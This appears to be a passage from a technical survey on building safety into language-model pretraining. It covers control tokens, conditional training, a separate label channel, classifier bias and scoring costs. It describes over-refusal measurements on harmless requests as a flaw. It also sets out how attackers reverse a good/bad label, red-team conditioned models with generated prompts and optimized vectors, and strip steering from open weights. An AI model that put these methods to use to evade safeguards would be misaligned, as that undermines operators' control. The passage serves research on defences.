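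None of this shows that safety has to come before post-training, because the method itself closely resembles post-training. Much of the data consists of requests and full answers in the model's chat format. The smallest model's average on general benchmarks rose from 30% to 59%, which suggests that it was learning to answer questions as well as to reason about harm. In practice, a developer can get a good deal of durability from a stage that costs little and is easy to repeat.

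This is also consistent with the charter experiment. Zhao and colleagues' later training did not involve safety, while Baines and colleagues' 164 examples contradicted the charter. A model may keep a learned behavior after extensive unrelated training, yet lose it after a few clear counterexamples.

### The same choice for specialist knowledge

Companies that want a model to know a specialist subject usually fine-tune a general one. Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, tried mixing the specialist data into pretraining as well. They trained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens and used three specialist datasets, on symbolic music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, of about 300 million tokens each. In the models that saw specialist data early, it made up as much as 5% of pretraining and was repeated many times. They then fine-tuned every model on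 the same data, stopping when its loss on held-out specialist text began to rise.

Mixing domain data into pretraining lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These reductions are small, but ordinary pretraining needed up to 1.75 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. On proofs, the model with early mixing outperformed one three times its size that was trained on proofs only during fine-tuning. Models with early mixing also lost less general knowledge as they specialized. Replaying general text during fine-tuning helped the models that got the domain data only at that stage, but did not close the gap.

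The explanation is overfitting. A model trained only on a small dataset soon starts to memorize it. In pretraining, the same examples are spread among billions of other tokens, so the model can see them many times before it starts to memorize them. One model that had seen the music data 33 times in pretraining still overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model seeing the data for the first time.

Small datasets were an exception. With 30 million tokens of music, adding the data in the last tenth of pretraining worked better, and with 3 million the model overfitted even then. By analogy, a developer with 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text could start early, while one with a few million tokens of carefully written refusals should probably save them for later.

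The analogy is limited because Baek and colleagues fine-tuned on the same material they had added to pretraining. Their result shows that early exposure prepares a model for further training on that material, but refusals have to persist through training on other material. Minder and colleagues' chemistry test is closer to that case, and there early exposure did not clearly protect refusals. Baek and colleagues' work also isn't entirely independent evidence for early training, since it comes from DatologyAI, a data-curation company, with direction from Pratyush Maini, the first author of *Safety Pretraining*.

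### The missing comparison with modern post-training

Every study that favors early intervention has compared it with fairly simple post-training. Maini and colleagues, Sam and colleagues, and Minder and colleagues used only supervised examples. Tice and colleagues added preference pairs, but their safety data dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while their test covered deception and the pursuit of power. The ordinary model therefore made bad choices 34% of the time after post-training that barely covered those topics.

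They list the methods they left out: reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, training focused on reasoning, constitutional AI, and *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Developers of leading models now use these methods routinely. The methods could make early intervention unnecessary by teaching the same values more efficiently, or make it more valuable if long reinforcement learning weakens whatever the model learned last.

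A fair test would start with three base models of the same size. The first would train on ordinary web text, the second would also get the rewritten pages, refusals and moral essays from the beginning, and the third would instead get an equal amount of synthetic text about harmless subjects. All three would then go through a full modern post-training pipeline. A copy of the first model would also go through a version of that pipeline that included the refusals and essays, so that it differed from the second model only in when it was trained on the safety material.

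The most useful result would be the number of extra safety examples the ordinary model needs in post-training to match the model with the pretraining intervention, at the same rate of over-refusal. Researchers could measure this by varying the number of examples and testing the models on direct requests and unfamiliar dilemmas. They would then repeat the measurement after customers' fine-tuning, with and without a little safety data mixed in. With three runs per corpus at Tice and colleagues' scale, the pretraining would take about 180,000 processor hours, which is a lot for a university but very little for a company that trains on tens of trillions of tokens.

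If a few thousand extra post-training examples closed the gap, a company that keeps its weights private would have little reason to rebuild its corpus. This seems more likely than not for refusals, because small amounts of replayed safety data have worked well. Results on the dilemmas are harder to predict, because adding safety examples in post-training barely changed them. For open-weight models, the test without replay matters most, since the developer can't make others include the safety data when they fine-tune the model.

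## Whether users and attackers can override the label

The main objection to control tokens is that anyone who can supply the good token, such as someone who has downloaded the model, can supply the bad one instead.

### A switch that works both ways

LAION, a non-profit that releases open datasets and models, demonstrated the switch in May 2023 and presented it as an advantage. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) describes a labelling model that reads about 2,000 words and produces descriptive labels for them, similar to film ratings or the content tags on fan-fiction sites. LAION then continued training existing open models on labelled text. It trained the version with 7 billion weights on about 2 million examples of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 4 billion tokens.

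In a toy demonstration, users could make a base model act as a helpful chatbot or a very unhelpful one by changing how they filled in the same kinds of labels, even though the model had received no instruction tuning and no examples of chatbots. Rallio wants users to choose their own labels, and argues that readable labels let outsiders debate a model's values, which they can't do when a company keeps its reward model private. This argument is good for labels about spoilers or reading level, but much weaker for labels about crime, because some users will want the setting that everyone else wants to avoid.

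The danger of reversing a label depends on what the bad label marks. In Korbak and colleagues' toxicity task, about 95% of sentences got the bad token. Writing $B$ for the average toxicity of those sentences and $G$ for that of the rest, the average for the whole corpus is

$$T = 0.95B + 0.05G$$

Since $G$ can't be negative, $B$ is at most about 5% higher than $T$. A user who supplied the bad token would therefore get something close to an ordinary base model, which anyone can already download. Prabhumoye and colleagues' toxic label is more dangerous because it came only before samples that scored 0.5 or higher, which made up 3.7% of the corpus. In Lee and colleagues' method, the control token enables hazardous biology answers, so the developer has to keep it secret.

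### When the developer runs the model

A simple defense for a hosted service is to add the good token to every request and block the bad one. Because a control token has its own entry in the vocabulary, the service's software can also split the token's name into ordinary text tokens when a user types it. This doesn't work for labels in plain English, such as LAION's labels or the phrases in INST, because a user can type those words into the prompt.

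Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own software and supply any token. Deleting the bad token before release wouldn't help much, because without a label, the model infers from context what kind of text to write, and a hostile opening would bring back the bad way of writing.

In the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, one participant writes that releasing the weights of a model with a "criminality" tag "would seem unwise". The participant suggests distilling it into a second model that behaves like the first with the tag permanently off, and releasing only the second. That model would be bad at writing crime fiction. It would also have only one way of writing, so the developer would lose much of the flexibility that labels provide.

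Labels are least suitable for protecting dangerous knowledge. An attacker can reverse a label with one token, but has to retrain a filtered model to restore the missing subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes isolating such knowledge in separate modules of the network, which a developer can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else. The developer could presumably also leave these modules out of a public release, which isn't possible when the knowledge is spread throughout the network.

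### Hostile prompts when the label is fixed

Controlling the label doesn't stop users from writing hostile prompts. Korbak and colleagues tested their models by *red-teaming*, a search for prompts that make a model misbehave. They put the good token before each prompt and blocked the bad token in the reply, as a careful service would. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, played the attacker. Each round had three steps:

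1. The target model writes 512 replies to each new prompt in a pool, and the scorer averages their misalignment.
2. The software draws four prompts from the pool, favoring those that produced the worst replies.
3. InstructGPT uses the four as examples to write 20 new prompts, which join the pool.

The researchers ran ten rounds and repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model and task. For toxicity, the pool started with difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

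After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models were still up to ten times less toxic or leaky than the plain ones. Filtering also held up well. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust on toxicity and the least robust on personal data. Its success on toxicity makes sense because it lowers the probability of an insult in every context, leaving no separate bad mode for a hostile prompt to bring back. But the same model did very badly on LAMBADA, so its low toxicity may also reflect a general difficulty completing text.

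None of the methods levelled off. Scores were still rising after the tenth round, so a more patient attacker would probably have done better.

An attacker also needs only one good prompt, and the averages hide the worst cases. These are the highest scores among the prompts printed in the paper:

| Task | Plain imitation | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 0 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data, items per character | 0.036 | 0.058 |
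| Code style, violations per character | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On personal data and code, the worst prompt for the marked model led to a worse score than the worst prompt for the plain model. The personal-data prompt was a list of placeholder email addresses, and the replies averaged one detected item every 17 characters. The model may have added more invented addresses to the list, which the detector would count like real ones. For code, the score includes the prompt, so a badly styled prompt raises the score regardless of what the model writes. Even so, these examples provide no evidence that marking helps against the most effective attacks on these two tasks.

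Korbak and colleagues also attacked models that had seen labels only in fine-tuning. Models that saw labels throughout pretraining always resisted the attacks better than those that saw them only in about the last 300 million tokens, and usually better than those that saw them only in the second half. On personal data, the attacker needed ten rounds to push the model with labels throughout to a score that a model with late labels reached after one. As in the tests without an attacker, the models with late labels had also seen far fewer labels.

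Two later studies attacked models trained with Maini and colleagues' interventions, including harmfulness tags. Sam and colleagues found that starting the interventions 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining made models much more resistant to optimized adversarial prompts, but only with Safe Beam Search. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found that combined interventions survive edits to a model's internals better than a single one.

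### A separate channel for labels

A control token enters the model through the same input as the user's text, so enough hostile text can outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues designed Mancelle, a model that reads its labels through a separate channel that the user's text can't enter. The larger version has 3 billion weights.

Mancelle also has many more labels than good and bad. Adding a label later would require pretraining again, so the researchers looked for a vocabulary that could describe almost anything. They started with 65,536 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on a Gemma 3 model. They used a language model to discard features that were inconsistent or hard to interpret, merged the remaining features that had similar descriptions, and kept the groups that best covered the corpus. This left 844 semantic units, each with a description in plain English.

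The training text consisted of educational web pages, cut into segments of about 256 tokens. The software labelled each segment as follows:

1. Run the segment through Gemma on its own and record which units become active anywhere in it.
2. Choose between 1 and 48 of the most strongly active units as positive labels.
3. Choose up to 48 inactive units as negative labels.
4. Leave out all the other units.

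The researchers varied the number of labels at random so that the model wouldn't depend on a fixed number. A segment containing the Mill Bridge page might have positive labels for traffic, local government and insults, and a negative label for cooking. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, the researchers replaced the next segment with one from elsewhere so that the labels would be a better guide than the preceding text. The negative labels there were units that the original segment would have activated most strongly compared with its replacement.

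A 27-layer network called the *encoder* processes only the labels. A *decoder* of the same depth and width reads and writes the text. Every decoder layer reads the encoder's output through *cross-attention*, a mechanism that lets one network look up information in another, but the decoder can't change that output.

Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}$$

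The first loss is the usual next-token loss, with the labels of the current and earlier segments as an extra input. The second trains the decoder to predict which of the 844 units will be active in the next segment. Each unit is a separate yes-or-no prediction, and the loss is the average cross-entropy over all of them. The model needs these predictions during generation because the next segment can't be labeled before it is written. It predicts the segment's labels, passes them to the encoder, and then writes the segment.

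An operator steers the model by blending chosen labels with the predicted ones or by replacing the predictions. The software can derive the chosen labels from a one-sentence description or from 144 example texts, half of them about the desired concept.

When the decoder predicts the labels, a hostile prompt could indirectly influence the control channel by changing those predictions, which would then change the encoder's input. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect such an attack to require access to the weights. A prompt can't influence the control channel this way when the operator's labels fully replace the predicted ones.

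### Attacks on the steering

In the tests, labels steered Mancelle toward concepts unrelated to the user's question. With the labels set to loans and mortgages, it answered a question about why Kobe beef is so expensive by writing about "high liquidity premiums in international real estate marketplaces". A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept was present, and separately for fluency and for answering the question.

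The attacker added text to the end of the question to make the concept disappear while keeping the reply readable. In the first attack, a language model proposed up to eight new endings for each concept and kept those that lowered the score. The second trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning for 40 steps. The third assumed access to the weights and optimized four input vectors that didn't have to correspond to real words.

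The table compares Mancelle with models that receive the concept in the prompt. Two of them are versions of Pythia, an older open model of similar size, that the researchers fine-tuned to follow steering prompts. A concept counts as broken if its score fell by at least half a point without a large loss of fluency.

| Method | Steering kept, proposed endings | Concepts broken, trained attacker | Steering kept, artificial vectors |
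|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, labels from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Mancelle, labels from a sentence | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned on steering instructions | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned on lists of labels | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary prompt | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, ordinary prompt | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |

The gap between 92% and 19% overstates the benefit of the separate channel, because Mancelle's post-training included 361,000 conversations with steered replies and the Qwen and SmolLM3 models' training did not. When Pythia was trained on the same conversations, with the concept written into the prompt, it kept 85% of its score under the first attack. It started from a higher score than Mancelle and finished at 1.41, above Mancelle's 1.23. Castillo and colleagues point out that this comparison favors Pythia, because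 its instructions had the same form in training and testing.

The separate channel was more useful against the stronger attacks. The trained attacker reduced Pythia's score to 1.14, while Mancelle's stayed at 1.33. With artificial vectors, Pythia scored 0.56 and Mancelle 1.06. Training a model to follow a prompt apparently protects the prompt against a few clever sentences, but not against an attacker that can optimize.

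All of these attacks used Mancelle's maximum steering strength, where the operator's labels replace the predicted ones, so they provide little evidence about whether hostile text could corrupt the model's own label predictions. Attacks at half strength would have had little steering effect to override, since steering raised the concept score only from 0.27 to 0.37.

### The matched control and the benchmarks

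Mancelle, Pythia, Qwen and SmolLM3 differ in their training data and in many other ways. For a closer comparison, the researchers trained a smaller Mancelle with 412 million weights and an ordinary decoder with 399 million, using the same text and recipe. Without an attack, the small Mancelle reached a concept score of 1.51, while the ordinary model reached 0.76 with prompting and 0.93 when fine-tuned separately for each concept. After the attacks, the small Mancelle scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

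The ordinary model looked about as robust as Mancelle when measured by the share of steering kept, though, because it had so little steering to lose. The matched experiment is therefore better evidence that the channel steers strongly than that it resists attack. The experiment also has no counterpart to the Pythia model fine-tuned on steering instructions, which was Mancelle's strongest competitor at the larger size.

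The benchmark scores show a cost. ChatCORE averages six tests after rescaling them so that guessing scores zero.

| Model | ChatCORE | ARC-Easy | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | 0.317 | 55.0% | 35.0% | 14.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.338 | 59.6% | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.431 | 85.2% | 57.0% | 68.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.438 | 88.6% | 57.6% | 67.7% |
| Mancelle-400M | 0.154 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 1.2% |
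| Ordinary decoder, 399 million weights | 0.221 | 35.8% | 30.0% | 10.4% |

ChatCORE understates the lead that Qwen and SmolLM3 have over Mancelle. Both scored zero on the school mathematics and spelling tests that count towards the average, most likely because they didn't give their answers in the expected format. They also trained on more than 20 times as much text as Mancelle, so their lead is weak evidence about Mancelle's design.

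Repetition can't fully explain Mancelle-3B's small deficit against Pythia, though Castillo and colleagues attribute it to training on the same 54 billion tokens almost ten times. At the smaller size, the ordinary decoder was trained with about as much repetition as Mancelle and still did much better. The size of the decoder isn't to blame either, because a 286-million-weight model with the same decoder as Mancelle-400M and no encoder scored 0.213.

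A more likely cause is the quality of the predicted labels. When the researchers gave an older version of Mancelle-3B labels computed from the correct answers, its MMLU score reached 92%. Those labels leak the answer, so the score doesn't measure the model's knowledge, but it does show that the decoder relies heavily on its labels. Inaccurate labels could therefore easily lead to wrong answers.

### Steering is not refusal

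None of these experiments tested whether Mancelle declines harmful requests. The attackers tried to remove a harmless topic from a reply, whereas someone attacking a safety measure usually tries to make the model produce something it is meant to withhold. Resistance to the first kind of attack may not carry over to the second.

Castillo and colleagues measured steering *away* from a concept, though without an attacker. Reversing the labels for the concept worked best and reduced fluency less than the rival methods did. A sentence describing what to avoid pushed the model more strongly toward the concept. An operator who used such a sentence to ask for replies without insults might therefore get more insults.

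Direct changes to the model's internals also weaken the steering. When the artificial vectors could alter values inside 14 of the decoder's layers, Mancelle kept only 28% of its steering. In another test, subtracting the concept's direction from the model's internal values removed up to 39% of the steering while the text kept at least 80% of its fluency. Models steered by ordinary prompts kept more of their steering under the same attack, which removed only 11% from the prompted Qwen model and 16% from the prompted SmolLM3.

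Castillo and colleagues have published the weights of Mancelle-3B, so anyone who downloads them can give the encoder any labels they like without using any of these attacks. The separate channel protects the operator's choice of labels only while the operator runs the model.

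## Label errors, over-refusal and the cost of annotation

An operator who keeps full control of the labels still depends on the classifier that assigned them before training. In the invented slur example, a slur had a probability of 0.05 in bad text and 0.0005 in good text. Suppose 1% of the text marked good is really bad. The probability of the slur after a good token is then

$$0.99 \times 0.0005 + 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.000995$$

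which is about double the intended figure. If 10% of the text marked good were bad, the probability would be about eleven times the intended figure.

These averages probably understate the problem, because errors cluster. A classifier that misses coded abuse will make most of those errors in threads where people are already arguing, which is where the developer needs the label most. If a fifth of the sentences labelled good in such threads were actually bad, the slur would have a probability of about 0.01 there, twenty times too high.

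The opposite mistake, marking harmless text as bad, changes what else the model will write but doesn't make slurs any more likely after a good token.

### Whose text the classifiers flag

Welbl and colleagues measured this by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold. The table gives the models' loss on two groups of held-out documents.

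| Documents removed | Share of corpus kept | Loss, documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss, documents scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Only about 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more on Perspective, so even the mildest filter deleted about 24 documents rated probably harmless for each one rated probably toxic.

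Filtering hurt the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more on sentences about women. Of the ethnic groups tested, filtering hurt predictions of text about Hispanic Americans most, although the unfiltered model had predicted that text best. Filtering also widened an existing gap in loss between tweets in African-American English and tweets in what the researchers call white-aligned English.

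Human raters then checked the models' output and judged that, after strong detoxification, most of the samples Perspective scored above 0.75 were not toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most heavily filtered model's samples that scored above 0.5. Agreement among the raters was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so no classifier trained on such judgements can be right about every text.

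Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace the bias to two causes. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with African-American English mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse is aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" turn up often in toxic comments. A classifier learns to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 after pretraining. One of them, which steers the model's activations with a toxicity classifier, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so higher is worse. Stronger detoxification widened the gap between the two groups of tweets. Crowdworkers found that all the detoxified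 models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English.

None of these models had control tokens, but Xu and colleagues expect conditional models such as CTRL to show the same bias. The models in the toxicity experiment by Korbak and colleagues may show it too, because the experiment used a version of Detoxify named "unbiased", which was trained on the same online comments that Xu and colleagues used to train their detoxifiers. Korbak and colleagues report no test of how their labelled models handle text about minorities.

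Suppose a classifier gives the good label to 5% of all sentences but to only 1% of sentences containing the word "gay". By Bayes' rule, that word would be about a fifth as common after a good token as in the whole corpus.

Such a gap can be almost invisible in the average loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output accepts a text of $n$ tokens with probability at least $\epsilon$, it raises the loss per token on that text by at most $-\frac{1}{n}\ln \epsilon$. A filter that let through one in a hundred texts about women would therefore add at most 0.046 to the loss per token on a 100-token text about a woman, while nearly removing women from what the model writes. The same bound applies to a single good token in front of a text. To find this bias, a developer has to count what the model generates for each group.

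More recent work suggests that the problem persists, though toxicity classifiers may not always be the cause. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies described in them. Filters that reduced harmful content also left vulnerable groups more underrepresented. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, examines whether filter scores from a one-billion-parameter model's corpus correlate with how well the model predicts each slang term. The correlation was significant for quality scores but not for toxicity scores, so a developer who fixes only the toxicity classifier could still lose slang from the corpus.

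### How accurate the SafeLM scores were

Maini and colleagues tested their scorers on web pages that GPT-4o-mini had graded from 0 to 5. In this table, recall is the share of pages GPT-4o-mini graded at or above a given level that the scorer also graded that high. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of a scorer's verdicts that are correct) and is averaged over the six grades.

| Scorer | F1 | Recall, grade 1 or higher | Recall, grade 3 or higher |
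|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | none | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard | none | 10% | 26% |
| Small classifier | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of the last two | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |

The bottom row shows the method they used. It misses few pages, but its F1 is lower than the small classifier's because it raises more false alarms. It still does much better than the profanity checker, a type of filter that developers had used on the Pile.

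If a tenth of a corpus were unsafe and this method passed 80% of the safe pages, about 0.6% of the pages it passed would be unsafe. That is close to the 1% in the slur example, although many of these unsafe pages would contain nothing worse than mild profanity. The grades also come from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, so the table measures agreement between models.

Some scorers made strange mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation, because the article jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball sending out radiation. A small Qwen model flagged Christmas worksheets for kindergartens as illegal activity. Word lists can also flag harmless text. To measure harmful content in a corpus, Maini and colleagues count phrases such as "suicide hotline" and "voter suppression", which probably appear mostly on help pages and in news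 reports.

### The same mistake under deletion, marking and rewriting

A classifier might wrongly flag a sentence like this invented one from a local news page: "Two fathers from the mosque spoke at the public meeting."

If the developer deletes flagged documents, the model isn't trained on the flagged sentence or anything else on the page. Losing one page by mistake matters little, but if the classifier repeats the mistake on thousands of pages about mosques, the model learns less about Muslims, and prompting cannot recover the missing facts.

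When a factual sentence about mosques is wrongly marked as abuse, its facts stay in the training data, but the model learns that such sentences follow a bad token. Given a good token, it will then tend to avoid the subject, even if it could write about mosques well with no token. An operator can at least test for this by running the same prompts with and without the token.

Rewriting might be worse than either. Maini and colleagues' rubric gives a score of 2 to brief, indirect mentions of religious belief, and in most of their rewriting prompts they tell Llama to explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive. Llama could therefore turn the page about the meeting into a lesson in which a teacher explains why the mosque needs careful handling. A model trained on many such pages could learn that Muslims are a delicate topic, a form of the stigma Xu and colleagues warn about. If the page scored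 4 or 5, the pipeline would invent a harmful request for it, and then a refusal. Maini and colleagues report no test for either effect.

The three methods differ much less in how they handle missed abuse. A text that the classifier wrongly passes stays in the corpus unchanged under all of them, and the model learns to imitate it. With marking, the missed abuse also carries the developer's endorsement.

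### Refusing harmless requests

Harmless pages labelled as harmful in the training data could also make a model refuse too often. When Minder and colleagues had Claude regrade pages with the top harm score, it rated most of them harmless or nearly so. If the dialogues made from such pages contain ordinary questions, they train the model to refuse ordinary questions.

Maini and colleagues checked for over-refusal with 300 requests from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts on subjects that sound controversial or dangerous. Their judge counted a reply as a full refusal if it only suggested an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. This matters because the rules for their refusal dialogues encourage the model to offer alternatives.

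The paper reports "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in its introduction but no apparent loss of helpfulness in its results section, where a caption describes the safety-pretrained model as *more* helpful. The results section is closer to the data, but 300 requests are too few to settle the question. If two models each refused about 10% of the time, the difference between their refusal rates would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, or somewhat less because both answer the same requests. The test could therefore easily miss a real increase of three or four points.

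Sam and colleagues used an easier test, everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. Introducing the safety data at the start or after 20% of pretraining slightly raised compliance under ordinary sampling but modestly increased refusals with Safe Beam Search. However, a larger share of the compliant replies were helpful.

Sam and colleagues suggest that early training on tags makes the search filter more precisely. The extra refusals are hard to reconcile with this, since every request in the test was harmless and a more precise filter should have blocked fewer of them. Another possible explanation is selection. A model may mostly refuse requests it would have answered badly, which makes its remaining answers look better without any improvement in the model. For example, suppose one model answers 90 of 100 requests and 72 of the answers are helpful, while another answers 85 and 70 are helpful.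 The helpful share rises from 80% to 82%, but the second model gives two fewer helpful answers.

Sam and colleagues count short circuits, where generation stops at a harmfulness tag, separately from refusals. But a user who makes a harmless request and gets a stock refusal has still been refused, so a developer comparing decoding methods should add together the short-circuit and refusal figures for harmless requests.

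Neither paper breaks down refusals by the groups of people a request mentions. Because toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text about minorities, it would be worth testing for refusals with matched pairs of requests, such as one for a wedding speech for a man and a woman and another for two men.

### Labels that a developer can't take back

A developer can fairly easily fix over-refusal caused by post-training data, but changing a pretraining label requires a new pretraining run. Castillo and colleagues call this "pre-committing". For example, if a developer labeled text only for toxicity and later wants to control medical advice, the model has no label for it. Adding one in fine-tuning loses the advantage that Korbak and colleagues found in using labels from the start.

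The threshold is also fixed once the model is trained. If a developer finds that the good token suppresses harmless writing about gay people, a better classifier won't help the existing model. It is sensible to store the raw scores with the text, so that a later run can use another threshold without scoring the corpus again. Rewritten text is harder to revise, because a new rubric or tone would require generating the affected pages again.

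Mancelle's 844 labels cover far more than toxicity, but the developer still has to choose a vocabulary before training. Castillo and colleagues trained the smaller Mancelle before finishing this vocabulary, so it uses an older set of 2,074 units. The vocabulary also contains mistakes made by the model that chose which features to keep. When the researchers inspected 150 features themselves, they agreed with that model's choices about 80% of the time.

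A broad vocabulary postpones the decision about values, because the operator can choose after training which of the 844 units to encourage. A developer who uses good and bad tokens has to decide before training what counts as bad. Deleting data or training on moral essays commits the developer to a set of values just as firmly.

### What it costs to score a corpus

Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2023 that scoring takes little compute compared with pretraining. The scorer can be much smaller than the model, and developers can compress the scorer or label only part of the corpus, as with PaLM 2. Castillo and colleagues report that annotation took 5% to 10% of their compute, and that it would have taken about 50% if they had trained on fresh text throughout.

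Both statements can be true. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and reading a token without training takes about two. If a scorer with $n$ weights reads the corpus once and a model with $N$ weights trains on it $E$ times, then

$$\frac{\text{scoring compute}}{\text{training compute}} \approx \frac{2n}{6NE} = \frac{n}{3NE}$$

The cost depends on the size of the scorer relative to the model, and on how often the model reuses the labels.

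| Scorer | Model being trained | Passes over the text | Estimated cost of scoring, relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, 124 million weights | 124 million weights | 1 | 33% |
| Detoxify, 124 million weights | 70 billion weights | 1 | 0.06% |
| Gemma, 4 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 1 | 44% |
| Gemma, 4 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 10 | 4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 1 | 137% |

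The first row matches Korbak and colleagues' experiment, in which the toxicity scorer was as large as the model. Their claim that scoring adds little compute was about the much larger models that companies train, as in the second row.

The Gemma rows come close to Castillo and colleagues' figures, though partly by luck. Their software saves work by running Gemma only up to the 22nd layer, but adds some by extracting the features. The rows differ tenfold because Mancelle was trained on the same 54 billion tokens almost ten times, while the labels needed computing only once. A developer with enough text to train in a single pass would lose that saving. But the same Gemma scorer would also work for a bigger model, and for one with 30 billion weights the 50% would shrink to about 5%.

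The last row is based on the assumption that Qwen processed every training token for Maini and colleagues' model once. In that case, scoring took more compute than pretraining. They don't report how much compute scoring took, and their small classifier would have needed far less on its own.

Detailed labels also take up space. Mancelle's compressed dataset occupies 2.7 terabytes, or about 50 bytes per token, while a token from its vocabulary takes only two bytes to store. At that rate, a labelled corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the corpus for the largest K2-Horizon model, would fill roughly 750 terabytes.

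### What it costs to rewrite 100 billion tokens

Maini and colleagues don't report the computing time for rewriting, but we can estimate it roughly with the same rule of thumb. For Llama, with 8 billion weights, writing 100 billion tokens takes about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Reading source pages of similar total length takes as many again, for a total of $3.2 \times 10^{21}$. Pretraining a model with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, the budget in Sam and colleagues' study, takes about $6.1 \times 10^{21}$. So the rewriting takes about half as many operations as the training.

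Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 hours each, which implies a speed of roughly $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ operations per H100 hour. At that speed, the rewriting would take about 2,800 H100 hours and the pretraining 5,400. Generating text is usually less efficient than training because the model has to produce tokens one after another. At a third of the speed, the rewriting would take about 8,400 H100 hours, more than the pretraining. These figures leave out the refusal dialogues, the moral essays and the discarded attempts at a good prompt.

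Maini and colleagues published the corpus, so other developers can reuse it, as Sam and colleagues did. Rewriting also takes less computation relative to pretraining as models grow, if the rewriter stays the same size. If the 8-billion-weight Llama rewrote the same one-sixth of the corpus for a model with 70 billion weights, it would use a little over 1% as much computation as pretraining. A developer of a model that size might well want a better rewriter, and one as large as the model itself would raise the figure to about 11%.
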